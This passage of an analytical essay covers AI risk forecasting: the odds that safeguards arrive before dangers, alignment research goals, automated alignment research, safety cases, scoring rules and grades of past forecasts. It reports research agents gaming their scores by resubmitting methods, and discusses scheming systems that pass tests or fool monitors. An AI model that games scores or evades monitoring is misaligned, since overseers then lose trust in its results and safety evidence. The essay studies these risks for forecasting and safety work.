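where S is the mean wait for the safeguard and D is the mean wait for the danger. If the safeguard's mean wait is 4 years and the danger's is 6, the safeguard has a 60% chance of coming first. If new evidence cuts the danger's wait to 3 years, that chance falls to 43%, although the safeguard still has the same 53% chance of arriving within three years.

If the same speed-up also halves the safeguard's average wait, to 2 years, the chance that it comes first returns to 60%. But once the safeguard arrives, the danger is on average only 3 more years away instead of 6, so companies have half as much time to adopt the safeguard and regulators have half as much time to write rules for it. If this work takes two years, the forecaster should estimate the chance that the safeguard arrives at least two years before the danger. This is the chance that it comes first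 multiplied by e^(−2/D), where D is the danger's average wait in years.

| Safeguard's mean wait | Danger's mean wait | Safeguard comes first | Safeguard comes at least two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6 years | 60% | 43% |
| 4 years | 3 years | 43% | 22% |
| 3 years | 3 years | 50% | 26% |
| 2 years | 3 years | 60% | 31% |

These figures assume that the safeguard is possible. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance it will never work should multiply every percentage by 0.8, which lowers the first 60% to 48%.

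### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula treats the two dates as independent, but both depend on AI progress. A forecaster who expects the danger sooner after reading METR's report on Anthropic should also reconsider when the safeguard will arrive, because the same AI systems can help with safety research. It is hard to judge whether they help safety research as much as capabilities research. In the third row of the table they help it less, and the chance that the safeguard comes first is 50%. A single advance, such as a new training method, could also produce a dangerous capability and make an existing safeguard obsolete.

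Some safety work also can't be done until the dangerous system exists. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained for long-running tasks. When a limited group of staff used it, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It could hardly have built those tests earlier, because nobody had seen the failures they were designed to catch.

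*AI risk microdynamics survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that a convincing test for misalignment would probably need transparency tools far ahead of today's, and that people are unlikely to develop such a test, or solve alignment, independently of AGI. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a safeguard can be finished only after the danger exists, the 60% in the first row drops to 30%. In the half of cases where the safeguard must come second, the risk depends on how long the gap lasts and whether the developer keeps the system contained until it closes. It therefore helps to forecast the date of wide release separately from the date when a dangerous system first exists.

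Deliberate pauses cause an error in the opposite direction, because they make the danger's date depend on the safeguard's. During the hold on its largest training run in August 2026, OpenAI used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. If the safeguard's mean wait is 4 years and the danger's is 3, pausing dangerous work for one year while safety research continues raises the chance that the safeguard comes first from 43% to 55%. If safety research runs at half speed during the pause because researchers can't study new systems, the chance rises only to 50%. With research at full speed, a two-week pause adds about half a percentage point.

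Forecasters also have to base both dates on the same assumptions. The AI Futures Project bases its dates on the fastest feasible pace of progress. If slower progress also slows safety research, combining those dates with a safeguard forecast that allows for pauses would make the safeguard look later, relative to the danger, than either forecaster believes.

### What became of stated goals

Companies have set few dated goals for safeguards against the most serious dangers. In July 2023, OpenAI said it aimed to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems far more capable than people to act as their developers intend, within four years. It committed 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the effort, and said it was optimistic but that success was not guaranteed.

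The safety research podcast AXRP discussed the plan with Jan Leike, who led the new team with Ilya Sutskever. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) explains that the team would first work out how to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. The safeguard therefore depended on a powerful AI system from the start, and faster progress in AI would have brought both the safeguard and the danger closer.

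Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. The four-year deadline does not arrive until July 2027, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, still called the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem. It would be very surprising if anyone solved it by the deadline. The goal also had no test to settle whether the "core technical challenges" had been solved, so OpenAI could in principle have declared success on evidence that others rejected.

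Anthropic's best-known goal is narrower. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, summarised it as reliably detecting most AI model problems by 2027. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. He argued that people can't stop the technology's progress but can influence the order in which they build things. This is the same concern as whether the safeguard comes first.

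That deadline is also still ahead, whether "by 2027" means the beginning or the end of the year. By October 2026, Anthropic had tested its alignment assessments less than it intended, which is a discouraging sign. The 2027 goal will also be hard to judge, because nobody can say whether a method finds "most" problems without knowing how many there are. Researchers can count the problems they plant, as in the auditing example, but a method that finds 90% of those may find a much smaller share of the problems that arise by accident.

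In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" Artificial General Intelligence?* had a median forecast of 1% from 212 people. The mean was 4.5% because a minority gave much higher probabilities. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines* explains that the control problem here covers alignment and other methods, such as restricting what an AI system can do.

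Two months earlier, the forecast was the same 1%, and Metaculus predicted weak AGI in April 2028, about three and a half years away. With constant and independent hazard rates, these forecasts would imply a median wait of almost 350 years for a solution to the control problem. The forecasters probably didn't believe that. More likely, they thought that researchers would need more advanced AI to work on a solution, or that nobody could confirm one beforehand. The question is also a poor guide to whether any useful safeguard will come in time, because "solved" is a very high bar and weak AGI might arrive well before AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.

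### What automated alignment research adds

Leike's plan depended on AI systems doing alignment research, and there is now some direct evidence that they can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users, jailbreaks and leaks of private information. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each problem. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received a score on three to five benchmarks. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours and could see the other agents' findings.

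The researchers took several precautions against score gains that did not reflect real progress. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger AI model. The score was a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. The researchers also hid one benchmark for each problem from the agents and rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability.

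On all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held for models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always on Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. The methods reduced the problems but did not eliminate them. In two runs on flattery, for example, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

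The agents also did better than people, although the comparison favoured the agents. Chen and colleagues gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead was probably luck.

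In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The true gap in alignment may be larger, since Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score. But the trial suggests that one generation of AI can do useful safety work on the next, so safeguards would arrive sooner as capabilities improve.

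The agents' success on all ten problems is much weaker evidence about problems that nobody has identified. If the ten were a random sample of everything that can go wrong, Laplace's rule would give a 92% chance (11/12) of success on the next one. But Chen and colleagues chose widely studied problems that researchers could already measure. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, their gains did not generalise well even within the same problem, so there is little reason to expect gains on ten known problems to extend to an unknown one.

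Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that automated research will deal with serious unknown failures before they do great harm. The forecaster thinks the ten successes had a 90% chance if automated research will manage this and a 60% chance if it won't, since known problems are easier in either case. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the forecast rises to 39%. For the milestone "automated research substantially reduces known failures in a leading AI system", the same results might have had a 90% chance if the milestone is coming but only a 20% chance if it isn't. The ratio would then be 4.5, and a 30% forecast would rise to 66%.

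Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to optimise without a benchmark. Some dangerous failures may also appear only in work lasting days, where each experiment takes far longer than 30 minutes, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that this is already happening. Among other remedies, Chen and colleagues propose training an AI model to predict which failures the next generation will show, using only information about earlier generations. Researchers could test this forecaster on past generations before relying on it.

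A different objection, from Bowkis and colleagues, is that automated research could produce a convincing but false conclusion that an AI system is safe, even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. Many steps in alignment research require judgements that people make badly, such as how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one. If people train these AIs by rewarding work they approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score, but they could not count cheating that their monitor missed.

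Even correct studies can mislead when someone combines them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next AI system is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that the system is scheming, and that a scheming system would pass each paper's test half the time, while one that is not scheming would always pass. If the tests are independent, ten passes lower the chance of scheming to about 0.02%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption that would let a scheming system pass every test, ten passes lower it only to about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times the figure for independent tests.

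Human research has the same weakness, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse when AIs do the research, because copies of one model share blind spots and can produce more papers than people can check. They also point out that most sciences correct such mistakes by trial and error, which is not an acceptable way to discover that a very powerful AI system is misaligned.

A forecaster should distinguish the announcement of a safeguard from the arrival of one that works. If there is a 60% chance that someone announces a working safeguard before the danger arrives, and a quarter of such announcements would be wrong, the chance of having a working safeguard first is 45%. Automated research could raise both the chance of an announcement and the share of announcements that are wrong.

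### Which questions would move the estimate

Conditional forecasts can help forecasters decide which developments to watch. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) has shown a 28% existential risk if AGI arrives in the 2030s and 16% if it arrives between 2040 and 2059. This fits the idea that later arrival leaves more time for safeguards. But conditional forecasts like these don't measure the effect of a delay. AGI might arrive late because AI improved gradually, and gradual improvement could itself make AGI safer.

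*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, presents a method for finding the most informative conditions. The researchers first interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each estimated the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, then named earlier events that would change that estimate and said by how much. Placed in chronological order, these events form a conditional tree, in which each branch ends in a revised estimate of this risk. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions and asked forecasters how likely some of the events were and how much they would matter.

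McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much an answer is expected to change the forecaster's mind. This depends on both how likely each answer is and how far it would move the estimate, as an invented example shows. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. A successful blind audit has a 30% chance of happening and would lower the estimate to 6%, while the lack of one would raise it to 11.7%. A serious AI accident has only a 5% chance of happening but would raise the estimate to 40%, while the lack of one would lower it to 8.4%. If uncertainty is measured as p(1 − p), answering the audit question is expected to remove 0.8% of it, and answering the accident question 5%. McCaslin and colleagues use a logarithmic measure instead, but the principle is the same.

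The two groups of forecasters valued very different questions. For the experts, who on average put the risk at 17%, the most informative question was whether there would still be no aligned AGI by 2070. The answer would remove an expected 15% of their uncertainty, but only 0.4% for the superforecasters, who put the risk at 0.25%. The superforecasters' top question was whether AI would unintentionally kill over a million people and the world would respond ineffectively. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a similar split, with worried participants most interested in alignment research and sceptics in lethal technologies and demonstrated harm.

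On average, the superforecasters would become less worried if there were no aligned AGI by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the forecasters took this to mean there would probably be no AGI at all. A question about a safeguard is therefore more useful if it also mentions the danger, for example by asking whether an aligned AGI will exist by the time any AGI does.

Public forecasting sites also had few questions about safeguards. Alignment accounted for only 12% of the topic labels that the researchers gave to AI questions on these sites. The most informative of the ten popular questions they tested was about the success of OpenAI's superalignment effort, but it would remove only 0.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

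These rankings are weak evidence about which questions matter most. Only eight superforecasters took part, four to six experts answered each question, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. One superforecaster's answers accounted for most of the high score on a question about AI systems shutting people out of banking, voting or travel. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of the risk a hundredfold if it happened.

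The method may be more useful for exposing disagreements than for ranking questions. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking the structure of someone else's tree and filling in your own probabilities. This shows whether you disagree about how likely an event is or about what it would mean. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the study's indicators to the public, each paired with the question about extinction. When the first of them resolve, people can check whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would.

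### Arguments for safety that change with the evidence

Conditional trees show how an estimate of overall risk should change, but a developer also has to decide whether a particular AI system is safe enough to use. The developer can set out the reasons in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI could use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

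Because a safety case lists its claims and the evidence for each, new evidence can show which part needs to change. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance that a system would attempt something seriously harmful, a 20% chance that tests would miss this tendency, and a 25% chance that monitoring would then fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% risk, below the developer's limit of 1%. Staff then discover a new kind of failure that the tests missed, as OpenAI's staff did. The developer raises the first estimate to 30% and the second to 60%, which increases the risk to 4.5%, so it must pause access. If better monitoring cuts the third estimate from 25% to 5%, the risk falls to 0.9%, and the developer can restore access.

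Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one takes the earlier failures into account. A system that can fool the tests may also be better at fooling the monitor, in which case the 5% is too low. Bowkis and colleagues mention networks of conditional probabilities for mapping such links in a safety case, but warn that some links will be unknown.

A developer that refuses to release a system until independent reviewers accept its safety case also changes which milestone is likely to come first. Suppose two developers act independently, and each has a mean wait of six years before releasing a dangerous system. The mean wait for the first such release is then three years. If the safeguard's mean wait is four years, it has a 43% chance of arriving before either release. If one developer commits to waiting for the safeguard and keeps its word, only the other can release a dangerous system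 beforehand. The mean wait for a dangerous release by that developer is six years, so the safeguard's chance of coming first rises to 60%.

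## Recording and scoring successive forecasts

A forecaster estimating whether a safeguard will arrive before a danger may revise both dates many times before either arrives. To judge those revisions later, people need to know what the forecaster believed at the time of each one and why. Memory is unreliable for this, as the commenter who misdescribed his own timelines discovered.

### What a forecast log holds

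A usable log has one entry for each forecast. The forecaster adds new entries but never edits old ones. The first two entries for the auditing example could look like this:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 January 2026 | 8 January 2026 |
| Question | Version 1: by 31 December 2028, independent auditors name the planted objective in at least nine of ten test models, in a single test | Version 1, unchanged |
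| Forecast | 11% by end of 2026, 21% by end of 2027, 30% by end of 2028 | 56% by end of 2028; earlier dates not yet recalculated |
| Forecasting model | Version 1: constant hazard rate | Version 1, plus one update by Bayes' rule |
| Data available | No blind test published | Auditors succeeded on three of four test models in a smaller trial |
| Reason for change | First entry | New evidence only: 60% likely if the milestone is coming, 20% if not |
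| What would change it next | The small trial: 56% if it succeeds, 18% if it fails. A silent 2026: 21% | A second success: 79% on new test models, 63% on the same ones. A failure on new test models: 39%. News that the developer ran five trials and published the best: 39% |

The yearly figures in the first entry let people start checking the forecast at the end of 2026 instead of waiting until 2028. The version numbers show that neither the question nor the basic calculation changed in January, so the whole rise came from evidence. The list of available data keeps readers from blaming the forecaster for missing something that nobody had published yet.

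Forecasters most often leave out the last row. Filling it in commits them to a size of update before they know the result, when they have less reason to exaggerate or play down its importance. It also lets readers check that the possible next forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average to the present one, as they should if the forecaster is coherent.

The AI Futures Project already does much of this. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* links to each forecaster's distribution, saved under its date. In replies to readers of its April update, the project also described what would change its forecasts. It said that clear evidence of time horizons growing faster than exponentially would make its timelines much shorter, and that a solid trend in coding uplift would be a better basis for forecasts than time horizons. By August it had adopted uplift as its favourite method, as it had suggested it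 might. But the replies contained no probabilities, so nobody can check whether the forecasts moved as much as the forecasters had expected.

### Revising on a schedule or when an assumption fails

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to keep calculations of AI risk up to date. Such calculations contain many assumptions, such as how often attackers attempt an attack, how much skill each step takes and how well defences work. The participants wanted a record of the evidence for each assumption and the confidence placed in it. The people maintaining a calculation could then see which assumptions a piece of news might have overturned.

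Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update forecasts, but they generally thought that a substantive change in the evidence should trigger an update and that a fixed schedule alone was not enough. Possible triggers include the release of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, a new test result or the failure of a core assumption. Forecasters who update only on a fixed schedule may react too slowly to rapid changes and waste effort when nothing has changed.

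Relying only on triggers has a weakness too, because a lack of news never triggers a review. If 2026 passes without news about auditing, the forecast should fall from 30% to 21%, but a forecaster waiting for an event would still show 30%. Small pieces of evidence can also go unnoticed if none justifies a review on its own. A short quarterly review, with extra ones when an assumption fails, would catch both problems. The AI Futures Project has ended up doing something similar. It plans regular updates, though other publications delayed its second-quarter one until August, and it rushed out its November update because of METR's report on Anthropic.

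Forecasters can only react to evidence they can see. Jackson and colleagues list threat intelligence, incident databases and records of AI use as useful sources, but companies and governments hold much of this information.

### Three scoring rules

Once a question is settled, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

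Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the milestone is reached and 0.09 if it isn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Because the Brier score squares the distance between forecast and outcome, forecasters get their best expected score by giving their true belief. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Suppose someone believes the probability is 30%. If the score were the distance itself, they could improve their expected score from 0.42 to 0.30 by answering 0% instead. With the Brier score, the same change would worsen it from 0.21 to 0.30.

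The logarithmic score is also proper. It uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(probability of the actual outcome)

The two rules differ most for unlikely events. If a disaster happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier scores, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The log score is therefore better at distinguishing between forecasts of rare dangers. But someone who said 0% and was wrong gets an infinitely bad log score, which no number of later successes can offset.

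If one forecaster's total log score over several independent questions is 2.3 lower than another's, the first gave the actual outcomes ten times the combined probability. A forecaster applying Bayes' rule would use the same ratio to reweight two forecasting models.

For a distribution over dates, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − I(t))² dt

F(t) is the forecast probability that the milestone arrives by date t, and I(t) is 0 before it arrives and 1 afterwards. The formula integrates the Brier score for "the milestone arrives by date t" over all dates, so the result is a length of time. Suppose one forecaster spreads the probability evenly from the start of 2027 to the start of 2031, and a second is certain the milestone will arrive at the start of 2029. If it arrives at the start of 2028, the first forecaster's CRPS is 0.58 years and the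 second's is 1 year. If it arrives at the start of 2029, the first scores 0.33 years and the second scores 0.

If the milestone might never happen, the CRPS needs an end date. Suppose F levels off at 80% and the milestone then arrives. Every later year adds 0.04 to the score, so without an end date the score grows without limit. People who compare forecasts should choose the end date beforehand, since a later one gives more weight to the forecasters' views about the distant future.

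### Scoring a forecast that changes

A forecaster who revises an estimate has several probabilities to score. Scoring only the last one would reward waiting until the answer is obvious, so the usual method is to score the current forecast on each day and average the scores.

In the sample log, the 30% forecast lasted only a week, so it would barely affect the average. Suppose instead that the trial result arrives after a year, and the forecaster says 30% for the first year and 56% for the remaining two. This example leaves out the reductions for time running out to keep the arithmetic simple.

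| Forecast | Brier score if the milestone arrives at the end of 2028 | Brier score if it doesn't arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 30% throughout | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 30% for one year, then 56% for two | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 56% throughout | 0.19 | 0.31 |

For the second row, the score is (0.49 + 2 × 0.19)/3 if the milestone arrives and (0.09 + 2 × 0.31)/3 if it doesn't. Revising improves the score by 0.20 in the first case and worsens it by 0.15 in the second. A bad score after a failure doesn't show that the revision was wrong. If 56% was the right probability given the trial, the expected score on each later day was 0.25 with the revision and 0.31 without it.

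If the average covers only the days before the question is settled, it can reward forecasts that are too high when a milestone might arrive early. Suppose the auditing milestone has a 30% chance of arriving exactly halfway through the three years and otherwise won't arrive. Each early day then counts twice as much if the milestone arrives as if it doesn't, so a forecaster who believes 30% gets the best expected score by saying 46%. Dividing the total error by the full three years in both cases, and counting the days after the milestone arrives as zero error, removes this incentive.

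### Events that have not happened yet

Many questions in a log will still be open when someone scores it, and leaving them out can badly distort the results. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each of ten milestones arriving by the end of 2030, and three have arrived by the end of 2026. Scored on those three alone, the forecaster gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If the other seven never arrive, the final score will be 0.57, worse than the 0.25 of someone who said 50% every time.

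The opposite mistake is to score every open question as if the milestone had been missed. Until the milestone arrives, this gives the best score to whoever assigned it the lowest probability. A fair interim check uses the same date for every milestone. The forecaster in this example should have recorded a probability that each milestone would arrive by the end of 2026, and an evaluator can score all ten probabilities now. If the forecaster gave a distribution over dates, the evaluator can calculate the CRPS up to the end of 2026 and score the rest later.

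These methods don't help with catastrophes that forecasters hope will never happen. Jackson and colleagues point out that insurers can check flood forecasts against flood records, but nobody can check forecasts of an AI catastrophe this way, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose. They suggest testing the parts of a calculation instead. If a calculation assumes that an AI system doubles a novice hacker's chance of success, researchers can test that assumption in a randomised trial with novices. Such a trial can show that one input is wrong, but it can't validate the whole calculation.

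The other option is to trust people who have done well on short-term questions, though their skill may not transfer to long-term ones. Short-term questions mostly reward knowing current trends and how slowly things usually change, whereas a forecast for 2100 depends on events without precedent. Forecasters also get feedback on short-term questions and can correct their habits. AI forecasters show how skill can fail to transfer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that they now match top humans on traditional questions, but that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones.

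### The first results from a large tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed partly to find out whether short-term accuracy is associated with particular views about long-term risk. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts on 172 questions. In September 2025 the organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year.

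Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks (competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and reading comprehension) and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
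| Result on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. That ratio would be very strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better if the four questions were independent, but all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Together they provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than four.

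The experts' advantage also did not extend to the full set of questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. The participants were also not pessimistic about technology in general, since they greatly overestimated the pace of progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

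Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. A forecaster could record both simple forecasts in the log next to their own, to see whether their judgement improves on them.

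Short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks, including the risk from AI, so neither the worried participants nor the sceptics had earned more trust. Short-term skill may be irrelevant to long-term questions, but the data are too weak to establish that. Suppose the right probability is always 30%, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 20%. It would take about 340 independent questions for the gap between their average Brier scores to reach twice its standard error. The tournament's 38 questions may have been too few to show who was skilled.

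More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% probability and domain experts 9%. This question can separate the groups clearly only if it resolves as yes, which would favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine. A no would favour the superforecasters' forecast by a factor of only about 1.09.

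### Near-term forecasts from the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, whose long-run expectations rose between 2025 and 2026, also makes forecasts that can soon be checked. For example, it forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours in April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. METR's 8 May measurement for Mythos Preview was 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the forecast period left.

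The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours corresponds to a doubling time of about seven months, METR's original long-run estimate. With a doubling every four months, the horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. After 8 May, the experts' median would be right only if progress almost stopped or METR published no higher measurement. A low result at the end of the year could therefore reflect a gap in testing. A median alone also can't be given a Brier score, which requires the probability each panelist gave to the horizon passing a particular length.

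AI systems overtook the panel's forecast for a hard programming benchmark even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 in which the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. According to a note under the results, the benchmark's hard section then had only 15 problems, and earlier AI systems had together solved three of them, with no system solving more than one. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the best score from about 7% to 33% but raised the number of problems that at least one AI system had solved only from three to five.

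### Todd's comparison of forecasters

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, it will take six to 18 months.

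Todd is on the LEAP panel and included his own forecasts. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He did better on the 80% time horizon, predicting 6 hours by the end of 2026. Of his five formal forecasts, three fell within his stated range and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. If these were 80% ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time.

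He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable if he gave the two trends similar weight, and the outcome doesn't show that it wasn't. He also assumed that a benchmark gain from 2% to 4% would naturally be followed by one from 10% to 12%, when he should have expected one from 10% to 20%. This was a calculation error. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both.

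The biggest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He says AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although mathematicians have yet to formally validate the proof.

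Todd's overall conclusion seems right for technical benchmarks, but he didn't score the forecasts systematically. He chose which ones to include, and most are single figures without probabilities. The timing also favours his conclusion, because in October 2026 an end-of-year forecast that AI has already beaten is known to be too low, but one that is too high can't be counted as wrong until the year ends. Todd admits that his own forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies may be too high. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment yet. The record therefore supports raising forecasts of test scores more than forecasts of economic change.

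His article also shows why a log should record how a date was determined. He says AI passed the three-hour mark in April, but METR's published measurement dates from 8 May. He may be counting from the release of Mythos Preview. The difference would change the answer to a question with a 30 April deadline.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario made enough specific predictions for its writers to estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, gives each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, it put reality at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised that estimate to 70–90%.

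To turn the pace into a date, the forecasters stretch the scenario's timetable from its start in April 2025:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

The scenario has coding fully automated around the start of 2027, 1.75 years after the scenario begins. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 2.33 years, until the middle of 2027.

| Pace | Basis | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest overall figure in the first grading | April 2028 |
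| 65% | Headline of the first grading | December 2027 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions in the first grading | May 2027 |
| 70% | Bottom of the August range | October 2027 |
| 90% | Top of the August range | March 2027 |

The 65% and 84% come from the same predictions and data. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had stayed closer to schedule than the rest. Treating all 15 equally gives computing nearly half the weight. The forecasters instead averaged within each category first, because they consider computing less central to their uncertainty than what AI systems can do with it. Their reason is sensible, but the choice makes the date seven months later.

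The formula also assumes a constant pace, but the first grading predicted that growth in computing power and research staff would slow. Simple stretching puts the period from full coding automation to superintelligence at late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for the slowdown with the project's forecasting model, the first grading put it at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The AI Futures Project's two grades are not directly comparable, because it changed the test between them. In August it removed old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing in late 2025, left out the computing power of the leading Chinese company for lack of data, and split one estimate of AI's effect on research speed into separate estimates for public and internal systems. Removing predictions whose dates have passed may be reasonable, since they describe the present less well. If the grades were comparable, the increase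 from 65% over the first nine months to 75% over the first sixteen and a half would imply a pace of about 87% in between, a considerable acceleration. To separate any acceleration from the effect of changing the test, the forecasters could apply both sets of predictions to the data from both dates, as in the four-run comparison of forecasting models.

The estimate of research speed-up, or uplift, shows how much one metric can distort a grade. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers explained that uplift's very low grade of 17% came mostly from the forecasters revising their estimate of the starting point. Suppose, using invented figures, that they thought AI was making research 1.2 times as fast in April 2025 and would make it 1.4 times as fast by February 2026, but later decided that the true figures were 1.05 and 1.22. Uplift would have risen by 0.02 from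 the old starting point, or 10% of the predicted 0.2, but by 0.17 from the corrected one, or 85%.

The AI Futures Project said this arguably makes the grade too harsh. The higher figure better measures how fast uplift is growing. But uplift started lower than the scenario assumed and has further to rise, so using the higher pace without correcting the starting point would make the forecast date too early.

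The scenario's revenue forecast was instead too low. Todd points out that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The AI Futures Project says its biggest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion, though it now doubts that the survey it chose measures this well. In the first grading, most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule. Those for mid-2026 did worse, because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort as the scenario described.

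Kokotajlo treats the grade as one more forecasting method and moved his August date for the Automated Coder one month earlier because of it. A small adjustment seems right because the grade relies on many of the same trends as his other methods.

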